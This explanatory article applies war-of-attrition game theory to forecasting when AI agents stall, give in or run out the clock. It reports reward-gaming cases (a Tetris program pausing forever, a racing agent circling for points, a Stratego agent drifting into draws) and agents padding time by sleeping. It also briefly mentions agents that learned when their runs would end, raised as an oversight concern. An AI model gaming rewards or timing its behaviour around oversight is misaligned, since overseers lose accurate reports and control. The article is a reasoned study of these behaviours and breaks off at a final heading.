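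The concession rate falls during the contest because the players with the least to gain leave first. In this example, it is about 0.2 per minute after two minutes and 0.11 after fourteen. If everyone's value were known and equal, the rate would stay constant. Records of many contests can therefore help a forecaster tell which version applies.

When the players draw their values from different distributions, the forecast may depend more on their reputations than on their actual values. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) analyzes a contest with a time limit, after which chance decides who gets the prize. As the limit becomes very long, the player expected to be weaker almost always quits at once, even if it values the prize more. With a shorter limit, that player quits quickly but not instantly, and players who look nearly alike still fight.

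A small chance that an agent will never give in can have a similar effect. In Levin's version of this model, suppose that two agents value the prize equally and lose the same amount by waiting, but agent A has a 5% chance of never giving in and agent B has a 1% chance. B then has an 80% chance of giving in immediately. A software agent may never give in for an ordinary reason, such as a harness that treats every unreadable reply as a decision to continue. This possibility affects the rival's best strategy only if the rival knows about it.

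With more than two unequal players, the order in which they act may be easier to predict than the exact times. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) studies a group that needs one volunteer to provide something for everyone. At most one player may volunteer at the start. Each of the others has its own activation time, before which it won't volunteer however much it values the result. So if ten agents are ignoring a shared chore, some may be closer to doing it than others.

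### Unequal budgets

When a shared deadline passes, both agents receive their expiry payoffs, but when one agent exhausts its own token budget, it has to drop out and its rival wins. Levin argues that if everyone knows which agent will run out first, that agent is bound to lose and should quit immediately to save its resources.

The forecast changes when agents can't see each other's budgets. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* (Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu, 2023) models players whose private budgets may be large or small. In the equilibrium that survives a restriction on players' beliefs, players with large budgets always fight, and those with small budgets fight until their resources run out, to build a reputation for having large ones. An agent that is nearly out of tokens might therefore hold out to the end, though it would quit at once if its balance were public.

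Huangfu and colleagues also find that greater inequality can make contests longer over one range and shorter over another. Knowing only that one agent has twice the budget of the other is therefore not enough to predict whether the inequality will lengthen or shorten the contest.

In *Wars of attrition with endogenously determined budget constraints* (2019), players first decide how much to invest in the contest, and this budget limits how long they can compete. In the symmetric equilibrium, they choose the budget at random and plan to use all of it. An observer who sees the budgets can therefore estimate well how long each player is prepared to stay. An agent that uses up its budget in such a contest hasn't necessarily lost track of time.

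### Costs that change during the contest

The standard model assumes that everyone knows in advance what each minute of waiting will cost. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) lets the costs change unpredictably, with each change helping one player and hurting the other. For example, market share may move back and forth between two firms in a price war. Both firms can see their current shares, but neither knows how they will change.

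This model has a single equilibrium, in which no player chooses at random. Each player fights on until conditions become bad enough for it, then surrenders. If conditions follow a random walk with no trend, a player's chance of winning depends on how close each side is to its surrender point. A player whose surrender point is three times as far away as its rival's wins three quarters of the time. A forecaster who can observe conditions should therefore update the forecast during the contest.

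Gieczewski's model also predicts a different pattern of contest lengths. In the standard model, the most likely time for a concession is the start, and later times are steadily less likely. In Gieczewski's model, few contests end at the start, because conditions take time to turn against one side. The probability of a contest ending at a given time rises to a peak and then declines. He suggests using this difference to tell the models apart. With AI agents, though, a shortage of early concessions could also mean that the agents took a few turns to realize they were in a contest.

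When the players are evenly matched and conditions change very slowly, the two sides together lose half the value of the prize by waiting, instead of all of it as in the usual random-timing equilibrium. If the prize is worth 10 and each side loses about 1 per minute of waiting, the average contest lasts 2.5 minutes instead of 5.

The single equilibrium requires strong assumptions. Conditions must not tend to return to the middle, and they must sometimes become so favorable that a player would profit from continuing even if its rival never surrendered. A siege doesn't fit the second assumption well, but Gieczewski argues that the results would be much the same if extreme conditions instead forced one side to surrender.

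### Many equilibria

The main objection to forecasting with a war of attrition is that it has many equilibria. The repair example with an expiry payoff of 4 has equilibria in which one agent gives in at once. It also has equilibria in which one agent gives in at the start with some probability, which can be anything between 0 and 1, and otherwise both give in at the usual rate of 0.1 until minute 8. The model therefore doesn't determine how long the contest will last or who will win, as Gieczewski points out.

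Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show that the game still typically has a continuum of equilibria when both sides have private information. Depending on the distribution of the players' values, these equilibria differ either in how aggressive one player is compared with the other or in how many players concede immediately.

The random-timing equilibria that most of the literature studies may also disappear under two small, realistic changes. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) let payoffs during the fight vary randomly and give the players different amounts for leaving. They conclude that if each player's choice depends only on current conditions, no equilibrium involves randomization, however small the variation and the difference between the players.

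Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, call this conclusion unwarranted. They show that unequal players can still randomize if they do so only when conditions reach particular levels. In their example, two firms are losing money in a declining market. Each time demand falls to a certain level, the firm with less to gain from selling its assets leaves with some probability. If demand falls to a second, lower level, the other firm leaves for certain. *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* adds an example that has an equilibrium of this kind but no equilibrium without randomization.

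Given this dispute, a forecaster has little reason to expect a smooth exponential curve when the agents are unequal. Unequal agents may still fight, however. If their costs vary, concessions may cluster at particular cost levels, which would be easier to see in a plot against cost than in one against time.

Some predictions don't depend on which equilibrium the agents reach. In every equilibrium of the repair example, no agent gives in between minutes 8 and 12, and at most 20% of contests reach the deadline. If agents gave in during the last four minutes in many runs, or if half the contests reached the deadline, the model or its payoffs would be wrong.

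Past records can narrow the forecast further. The equilibria in that example differ only in who may give in at the start and with what probability. If 30% of earlier contests ended immediately, the forecast for reaching the deadline is 70% of 20%, or 14%. This assumes the agents keep playing the same equilibrium, which is more plausible for repeated runs with the same models and prompts than for a new pairing.

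When the agents are clearly unequal, several of these models predict that the weaker one will give in first. They include Levin's version with stubborn players, Myatt's with a long time limit, and Gieczewski's with slowly changing costs. The usual random-timing equilibrium predicts the opposite, which Gieczewski calls implausible. But Décamps and colleagues cite a model of a declining market in which the firm that seems better able to endure may leave first.

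### A test with language models

The language-model war of attrition mentioned earlier comes from Huh and Mohapatra's *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, competed for a prize worth 5 to each. They could send each other messages, and in each round they decided whether to continue or surrender. The first round cost 2, and each later round cost half as much as the one before. If neither had surrendered by round 30, the game ended and counted as a mutual surrender, in which both paid their costs and neither won.

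This war of attrition is unusual because its costs fall each round. A player's total cost can never exceed 4, and the player pays 3.5 of that in the first three rounds. By round 10, another round costs less than 0.004, so players have almost no reason to give in. If players can surrender before paying for a round, then in the random-timing equilibrium each player gives in with probability 29% in round one, 17% in round two and 9% in round three. By this calculation, 71% of games should end in the first three rounds, about 24% should last until round 30, and 5% should end in between.

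The early endings appeared even before Huh and Mohapatra trained the model further, but the untrained players were also recorded as surrendering together in a notable share of games, especially near the end. These late mutual surrenders are weak evidence of poor play, even though a player who has held out for 28 rounds saves almost nothing by surrendering. The label also covers games in which both players continued until the limit, and about a quarter of games also end this way in equilibrium.

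They are even harder to interpret because the program treated any unusable reply as a decision to continue. Huh and Mohapatra say that in one comparison, where a module for numerical inputs caused more errors, this produced more mutual surrenders in the final round. Two players that repeatedly gave unreadable answers would look exactly like two determined opponents, so a forecaster who uses such records should count the errors separately.

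Fine-tuning reduced mutual surrenders to zero, and more games ended with only one player giving in. The equilibria without randomization predict this result, but the training was designed to produce it. Huh and Mohapatra rewarded the model for choosing equilibrium actions and following the required answer format, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer errors. Both players also used the same trained weights, which probably helped them agree on who should give in. When Huh and Mohapatra removed the stage in which players reflected on the previous round, the fine-tuned players did only about as well as the untrained ones.

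Their results include Chicken, a single-round game in which each driver wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. The players exchanged sensible messages but still struggled to settle on one driver swerving and the other staying. They reached that outcome reliably only after the researchers added another language model that could adjust the players' instructions and fine-tuned it. A forecaster shouldn't assume that letting models like these talk will be enough to select an equilibrium.

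Huh and Mohapatra also tested a version based on Gieczewski's model, with costs that changed during the game. Those games ended later, which fits his prediction that contests rarely end at the start. The support is modest because only the direction of the change matches, and other differences between the two games could have caused the later endings.

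## Finding what the agent is paid for when time runs out

Huh and Mohapatra's players won nothing if their game reached round 30, and any forecast of their behavior depended on that payoff. For an optimizing agent, the expiry payoff is the score that its program or training gives a run that ends without a result. The designer may never have thought about that score, so it is easy to get it wrong by using the payoffs the designer had in mind.

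### A rule for three outcomes

Suppose an agent can make one decisive attempt or let the time run out. Its payoff is S if the attempt succeeds, F if it fails, and N if time runs out with no result. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F. As long as success pays more than failure, the agent should make the attempt only if

p > (N − F) / (S − F).

This is ordinary expected-value arithmetic rather than a published finding about AI agents. The table applies it to some possible scoring schemes.

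| Success | Failure | No result | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Any chance |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Any chance |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | More than 90% |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | None: a certain failure is still better than no result |

An agent with a 40% chance of success should do nothing under the first scheme and make the attempt under the second, even though the schemes differ only in the score for an unfinished run.

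The rule is exact only at the last moment. Before that, the agent could wait and try later, so N has to include the value of that option, as in backward induction, plus any reward the agent collects while it waits. Discounting also changes the threshold. Suppose failure and expiry both score −1, but expiry is 100 steps away. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty counts for only 0.37 now, so the agent needs a 32% chance of success before an immediate attempt is better than letting time expire. A designer who penalizes timeouts to discourage stalling may therefore leave some of the incentive to stall.

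### A program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games without built-in knowledge of their rules. The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, which hold values such as the score, the level and the player's position. From a short recording of Murphy playing, the program picks out combinations of bytes that tend to go up, and it treats further increases as progress. It keeps 40 candidate sequences of button presses, simulates each for up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds), and commits to the ten frames of input that seem to lead to the best futures.

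This worked well on Super Mario Bros. and badly on Tetris. The program stacked the blocks carelessly and never cleared a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

Pausing was probably the best move the program could find by its own measure. Its objective rewarded bytes going up and had no term for winning or losing. Some bytes, such as frame counters and the music position, go up whatever the player does, and Murphy suggests that a paused game therefore looks like modest progress. So N was slightly positive, clearing a line looked unlikely in the simulated futures, and losing would have interrupted the gains. No clock ended the paused game, so the program could collect this small payoff for as long as it ran.

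The same program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, when its character was in trouble. It tried random input sequences for about a thousand frames until it found a promising one, then unpaused and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the search never found anything better than staying paused. An observer who saw only the first thousand frames of each pause couldn't have told which one would end.

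The program could pause only because Murphy had pressed the start button to get through the opening menus, which put that button among the moves the program copied. A forecaster therefore needs to know which actions let an agent delay the ending, as well as how the ending affects its reward.

### A Stratego player that drew winning games

Stratego is a board game in which two players, each with 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the other, try to capture the opponent's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that trained by playing against itself and reached third place on the largest online Stratego platform. Under the paper's rules, a game ended in a draw after 2,000 moves, or after 200 consecutive moves without an attack, and the agent's input included how close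 the game was to each limit.

DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares, threatening the same weaker piece again and again. Some of its games against people ended in draws when it could have won.

The payoffs explain only part of this. In one position, DeepNash's estimated value was 0.403, which Perolat and colleagues translate into a winning chance of about 70%. That fits a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An early win was worth no more than a late one, so DeepNash lost nothing by shuffling while the draw was far off. But under these payoffs, an agent with a better than even chance of winning should attack before the 200th quiet move. If DeepNash had such odds in the drawn games, it made a mistake that a forecast from the payoffs alone would not have predicted.

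Perolat and colleagues left the payoffs alone and altered the clock that the agent saw. If r is the fraction of the 200 quiet moves already used, they replaced it with

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)².

When 100 quiet moves were left, the agent's input now showed 50. This adjustment, called "eagerness", was applied after training together with a limit on repeated threats, so it is unclear how much the altered count achieved by itself.

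DeepNash's opponents could also gain by waiting. The trained agent gave every legal move some probability, including obvious blunders, so a patient opponent could make neutral moves until it blundered. If an agent blunders on one move in 200, an opponent who waits through 100 of its moves has a 39% chance of seeing at least one blunder. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed moves with a probability below 3%. When a rival makes mistakes, a forecaster should add the expected gain from those mistakes to the value of waiting.

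### A boat that never finished its race

An agent can also delay while staying busy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect it. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

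Finishing would have ended this income. A monitor that looked for inactivity would not have flagged the agent, because it kept circling. Suppose an agent earns 3 points every ten seconds by circling and a bonus of 30 for finishing. With more than 100 seconds left, circling until time runs out earns more than finishing at once. The best plan is to circle for as long as possible and cross the line just before time runs out, or never to cross it if there is no bonus. The forecast therefore depends on the rate of income from continuing, multiplied by the time left.

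### Dividing a penalty by the length of an answer

In language-model training, the code that turns rewards into updates can also change the payoffs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Training then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

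The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 per token in one of 10,000. Training then favors longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the right ones. In effect, the update treats a wrong answer of length L as if its payoff were −1/L, even if the reward function gives every wrong answer −1, so a model that is likely to fail loses less by writing a longer answer.

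Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on math questions with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by answer length or by the spread of rewards. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With the original, they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. The corrected version limited that growth and produced substantially shorter wrong answers on test questions. So the bias probably explains some of the growth, but not all of it. Because the corrected version removed both divisions at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

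They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They speculate that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length. A forecaster who read only the published formula would have gotten the agent's payoffs wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers push in opposite directions. A simple case supports this. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores 0.75 above the average reward and each wrong one 0.25 below, so the totals are 3 and −3. If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, the pushes toward shorter and longer answers cancel. They don't cancel when training uses only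 right answers, which favors short outputs, or only wrong ones, which encourages long outputs, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a related experiment with supervised training, in which a model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote more than one that learned only from right answers.

More recent measurements point the same way, but the effect varies. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to grade-school math problems from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. The change is small, the sample was only 100 questions, and the model may also have been getting different questions wrong by the end. An improving model fails mainly on harder problems, which may need longer answers.

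Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared GRPO's averaging within each answer with averaging over all tokens in a group, which weights every token equally. When they averaged within each answer, one small base model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. A second model, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, trained stably under the same method. They attribute the difference to the spread of lengths among answers to the same question, which was more than twice as large in the first model. The bias therefore matters more when a model's attempts at one problem vary widely in length.

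### What a cut-off answer earns

The training system *DAPO* gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a cut-off answer scores the same as a wrong one, any chance of being right makes it worthwhile to answer before the cutoff. *DAPO* first penalized cut-off answers, then left them out of the training update. Leaving them out raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition math test, from 30 to 36.

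Leaving out a cut-off answer has the same direct effect as giving it an advantage of zero, which is what an average answer gets. N is then the average reward for that question, so the three-outcome rule gives a threshold equal to the model's usual success rate on it. By this calculation, leaving out cut-off answers still favors running past the limit when an attempt is less likely than usual to succeed. For example, if the model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, an attempt with a 10% chance of success does better by running past the limit than by answering.

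Nohara and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested a method that samples 16 answers and trains only on the 8 shortest. The method's inventors had reported that it shortened outputs, but in this test outputs became longer than with no length control. Nohara and colleagues suggest this happened because the model could no longer learn from its long wrong answers. The evidence is indirect, because the method also discards long right answers and many answers that never reached the limit.

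The graduated penalty that DAPO added later creates a different incentive. It starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 20,480. A wrong answer therefore scores −1 at any length up to 16,384 tokens, −1.5 at 18,432, and −2 at the limit. A model that cannot solve the problem should stop by 16,384 tokens but gains nothing by stopping earlier, so a forecaster might expect some failed attempts to end just before the penalty starts. Adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41.

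DAPO next replaced averaging within each answer with averaging over all tokens. The team had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the old averaging hardly penalized. The change raised the score by only one more point, but training became more stable and answer length grew in a healthier way.

Partial credit can also reward an agent for continuing too long. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer, so that training could treat the reasoning before it more favorably. Under that rule alone, an answer that reached the limit before making a mistake would not have been penalized, so every part of a cut-off answer was counted as wrong. When the valid part of other wrong answers received full positive credit, answers averaged 1,959 tokens and 64.0% accuracy, compared with 1,506 tokens and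 65.7% without that credit.

### Other reasons for long answers

A model may write more because longer answers are more often right. Han and colleagues derive a formula for this when training averages over all tokens. Every token except the last is a choice to continue, so they add up the advantages of these choices and subtract those of the choices to stop. For a group of G answers whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the result is

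Gσ(L_right − L_wrong),

where L_right and L_wrong are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. Under this kind of averaging, training lengthens answers only if the right ones are already longer. The formula assumes that every answer ends by itself, so it doesn't cover cut-off answers.

Longer outputs can also make a model's most common answer more accurate while making its individual answers less accurate. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when they averaged over 12,000. Individual answers varied more around the most common one when outputs were longer. But across most of the tests, the most common answer was more often right with longer outputs, so the additional tokens did more than use up time.

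Technical faults can change length as well. When Nohara and colleagues updated a model 16 times on each batch of answers, its answers became shorter and its scores fell. With one update per batch, its answers grew steadily longer. They link the decline to small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model.

GRPO does not always lengthen answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that answers shrank almost to nothing under standard GRPO, because the model could get the reward without writing out any reasoning. With a richer reward but no length penalty, the answers grew uncontrollably.

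*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) shows that directly penalizing the length of wrong answers can eventually stop a model from reasoning at all. The problem is worst when every answer in a group is wrong, because length is then the only difference between them. If a group contains two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, GRPO divides by the spread of their rewards and gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as it would give one right answer and one wrong one.

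### Checking a reward function for its expiry payoff

A forecaster needs to read the loss code as well as the reward function. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that this code contains choices that the published equations leave out. These choices are easy to confuse. The guide says that averaging over all tokens spreads the penalty on long wrong answers too thinly, but Liu and colleagues showed that this happens when the code averages within each answer. A forecaster can use the following steps, which combine the rule with the cases above.

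1. List every way a run can end, including draws, crashes, unreadable replies and voluntary exits, and find the score that the code gives to each. Run the code on an unfinished example if the score isn't obvious.
2. Work out what the agent earns or loses per step while it waits, and multiply by the time left. Include partial credit, survival bonuses and any counter that rises by itself.
3. Check whether success ends that income. If it does, compare the bonus for finishing with what the agent would earn by continuing.
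4. Look for actions that postpone an ending, such as pausing, sleeping or repeating a move.
5. Discount each payoff back to the moment of the decision.
6. For a trained model, find out whether training penalized runs that reached the limit, left them out, or estimated what they would have earned by continuing, as partial-episode bootstrapping does. Check what the code divides by, too.
7. Calculate the threshold and compare it with the agent's success rate on similar tasks. If the two are close, a small error in the payoffs could reverse the forecast.

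## Checking whether an agent can track time and what it does with time left over

A forecast based on payoffs assumes that the agent knows how much time is left. Time-aware robots receive that number as an input. A language-model agent usually has to find it by running a command that prints the time or reading timestamps in its own records. Before applying backward induction to such an agent, a forecaster should check that it can tell the time, does so in practice, and acts on what it finds.

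### Asking an agent how long it takes

The simplest test is to ask an agent how long a task will take it, and then time the task. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, did this with 68 short tasks, such as writing code or a summary. GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too high, and estimates from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were 3.6 times too high. Two small open-weight models came closer on average, but their estimates were not reliably related to the actual times.

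GPT-5 was also bad at picking the longer of two tasks when the one labeled as harder was quicker. It got only two of the 11 such pairs Garikaparthi chose right, probably because it judged by difficulty. Estimates made after a task were no better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8, and 30 seconds for multi-step tasks that had taken ten minutes. The two estimates are so similar that the model was probably giving a stock answer.

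An agent that gives about the same time estimate for most tasks can look accurate by luck. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuild programs from scratch. Both models estimated that most of the programs would take them roughly an hour and a half. Opus's runs averaged 85 minutes, so its estimates seemed good, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and its estimates were about four times too high. A forecaster should therefore check whether an agent's estimates rise and fall with the actual times, as well as whether they are right on average.

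The newer agents in the main AgentTime experiments passed that check. They were Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in the company's Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent forecast how long it would need for each of 222 tasks and did the tasks in separate sessions without a time limit. The forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the actual times, but most were too high, including 83% of Sol's. The typical error was a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable.

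### Removing the clues

To find out what an agent's estimates depend on, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeatedly asked each agent how long its finished runs of 23 tasks had taken, each time giving it less information about time. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Accuracy changed little when the agents lost all their tools, or when they answered from a replayed transcript, because they were still reading the time from file dates, test reports with durations, and other records in the transcript.

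When the researchers deleted those cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4. Fable's nearly doubled and Astra's rose two and a half times, both reaching about 2.6. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' private reasoning, so the missing cues may not explain the whole increase.

Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Excluding those questions, the typical errors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. A long transcript shows how much work an agent has done, even with every timestamp removed. In another preliminary study, the number of visible events in a run correlated with its running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. An agent could roughly estimate the elapsed time by counting its steps. Removing the clock is therefore not enough to make an agent lose track of time on a long task.

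### Estimating what a budget still has to cover

An agent also needs to know how much more time or money the task will take. Lin and colleagues asked five models during a run whether the task was still achievable. If a model said yes, it also had to give a range for the tokens, turns or money it still needed. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the ranges were more often too low than too high.

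Agents tend to overestimate minutes and underestimate budgets. The two findings come from different models and tasks, and nobody has explained the difference. Until someone does, a forecaster should measure the bias in whatever unit the deadline uses.

An agent that underestimates how much work is left can use up its budget without meaning to. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tokens left and needs 1,500 to finish. It should stop or ask for more, but if it thinks it needs 800, it will continue until it runs out. In the failed runs that Lin and colleagues studied, the models usually did not recognize that they would fail until the last fifth of the run. Skill at the task helped little, since success had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the ability to predict whether a task was still feasible.

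Training helps with part of this. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could tell whether a box-pushing puzzle was still feasible only 25.5% of the time, and training it on examples of good answers raised this to about 90%. Predicting the amount was harder, and after further training by reinforcement learning, only 47% of the ranges it predicted contained the true figure. Models trained on one task also kept at most 36% of their reward when tested on another.

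The models' answers were useful even without training. Stopping each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A forecaster who can question an agent during a run may therefore learn that the agent is going to fail, even if it would not have stopped by itself.

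### Knowing the time and acting on it

An agent can be told the time and still not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested models on conversations in which a user asks about something the agent has already looked up. Whether the agent should look it up again depends on how long ago it did so and how fast the information changes. A stock price usually goes out of date sooner than a published regulation. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with human judges, where guessing scores 50%.

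In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions in which it could accept a sample, reject it or continue working on it. The prompt listed how long each action took and when work had to end. There was never enough time to continue, but the model had to infer this from the times given.

Accepting a good sample earned 1 and accepting a bad one lost 1, so Barazandeh and colleagues could calculate the best choice exactly. When Haiku answered directly, its choices were worth 0.268 less than the best ones on average. Most of this loss, 0.189, came from asking to continue when it should have accepted. When Haiku reasoned first, the total loss fell to 0.057. So a model given all the numbers it needs may still continue when it should stop, unless it reasons before answering.

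But the calculation also takes time. In a later experiment, the system rejected the sample if no answer arrived within 2.1 seconds. Haiku's late answers would have been worth about five times as much as its punctual ones, because it took longest on the decisions where reasoning helped most. When the deadline is short, a forecast that assumes careful reasoning may predict an answer that the agent would reach too late.

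In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 665 runs in which seven models worked on research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent checked the time in only 10.1% of the runs. A forecaster can count such checks in old transcripts before assuming that an agent will respond to its deadline.

### Asking agents to work for a set time

The main AgentTime experiment measured what agents do when a user asks them to work for a particular length of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks covering science questions, programming, web research, slide editing and automated research. At the end of each task's prompt, they added an instruction to work for the full requested time and complete the task as well as possible within it. Each agent did each task three times in fresh sessions, with a different requested duration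 each time. The durations usually increased by a factor of four, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours.

The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits, so the agents decided when to stop. A hidden cutoff ended any run that lasted twice as long as the longest time requested for its task. The agents could check the time, but the timer that measured their runs was outside their working environment.

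| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Typical error | Growth in running time when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9× | 1.9× |

Most of Astra's errors were small overruns on the shortest requests. An agent has to finish a 75-second request within 79 seconds to be on time, which leaves little room when it can stop only between steps. Sol also ran late on short requests, but it was on time for 64% of the longest. Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests, at a median of 1.8 times the requested time. It stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time.

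The last column compares runs of the same task. The researchers gave longer requests to harder tasks, which take longer anyway, so pooling all the runs would have made Fable seem much more responsive to the requests than it was.

Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, which could have caused the difference, so the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks and compared 98 runs for each combination of model and harness. Astra was on time in 61% of runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, while Fable was on time in 1% in Codex and 5% in Claude Code. When the requested time became sixteen times longer, Astra's running time grew about ninefold in Claude Code, and Fable's about doubled in Codex. The model accounted for most of the difference, though the swapped runs went through a different provider, which may have slowed some of them.

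In both harnesses, Fable often thought about a question before checking the clock, then counted the requested time from that first check. This can explain why it overran some short requested times, but not why it stopped early on long ones.

### What an agent should do once it has finished

Suppose an agent has finished its task with time left over. Let D be what it gains by lasting the full time, b the expected gain from more work, w what it loses by waiting and e what it loses by working. Returning at once is worth 0, waiting is worth D − w, and working until the end is worth D + b − e. The agent should wait rather than return if D is larger than w, and work rather than wait if b is larger than e − w. This arithmetic is not from the AgentTime study.

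Waiting takes very little effort when one command can sleep for fifty minutes. So an agent that gains anything by running for the full time should do so, and it should sleep through the time left over unless more work is worth the extra effort. If the agent gains nothing by running for the full time, its running time should depend on the task and hardly at all on how long it was asked to run.

Fable mostly fits the case where D is close to zero. On the five most open-ended benchmarks, where there is always more to improve, it ran about 8.5 times as long when the requested time was 16 times longer. On the other thirteen, it ran only 1.6 times as long. In one optimization task, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked to work for 10, 12 when asked for 40, and 61 when asked for 150.

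But Fable did sometimes wait. In one run, it was asked to take 75 seconds on a science question, had the answer after about 20, and kept checking the clock until the time had passed. On another question, it took 1.6 minutes when asked for 1.25, but only about 0.6 when asked for 5 and 0.7 when asked for 20. The agents' only tool on these questions was a clock, so they couldn't sleep, and waiting longer meant checking the clock more times. Fable may have put a small value on lasting the full time, enough to wait out one minute but not twenty. That would explain the pattern, though a few questions are not much evidence.

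Astra behaved as if D were larger, since it lasted for at least 95% of the requested time in 97% of its runs. The researchers read transcripts to see what it did at the end. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a necessary job was still running. Of 49 punctual Astra runs on tasks that required tools, 11 met this standard, 24 rechecked earlier work and 14 slept after appearing to finish.

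Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, including questions, 14 (9%) slept and 74 (47%) rechecked earlier work. All 14 runs that slept were among the 49 with tools, so 29% is probably a better guide than 9% to how often a punctual agent with a command line will sleep. For Sol, the comparable figure was 3 of 13 runs.

Working longer seldom helped Astra. Between the shortest and longest requested durations, its score stayed the same on 64% of tasks, rose on 23% and fell on 13%. Some of the rises were probably chance, since scores also fell on some tasks and each agent did each task only once per duration. Gains on particular tasks could still be large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

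Astra rechecked its work five times as often as it slept, although gains this rare would predict that it usually sleeps once it has finished. Perhaps checking seemed worthwhile because Astra couldn't see its score. The instruction also asked it to work for the full period, so sleeping until the end would not have followed it literally. The arithmetic predicts that Astra will stay, but predicting what it will do while it stays requires better estimates of b and e.

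Ofengenden and Andriushchenko warn that neither sleeping nor returning early is evidence of evading monitoring. They see a possible risk, though, in agents that are good at managing time. They cite an outside investigation of agents that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. The two researchers leave it to future work to test whether agents that sleep or stop early also behave differently under oversight.

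### Stopping while there is still something to gain

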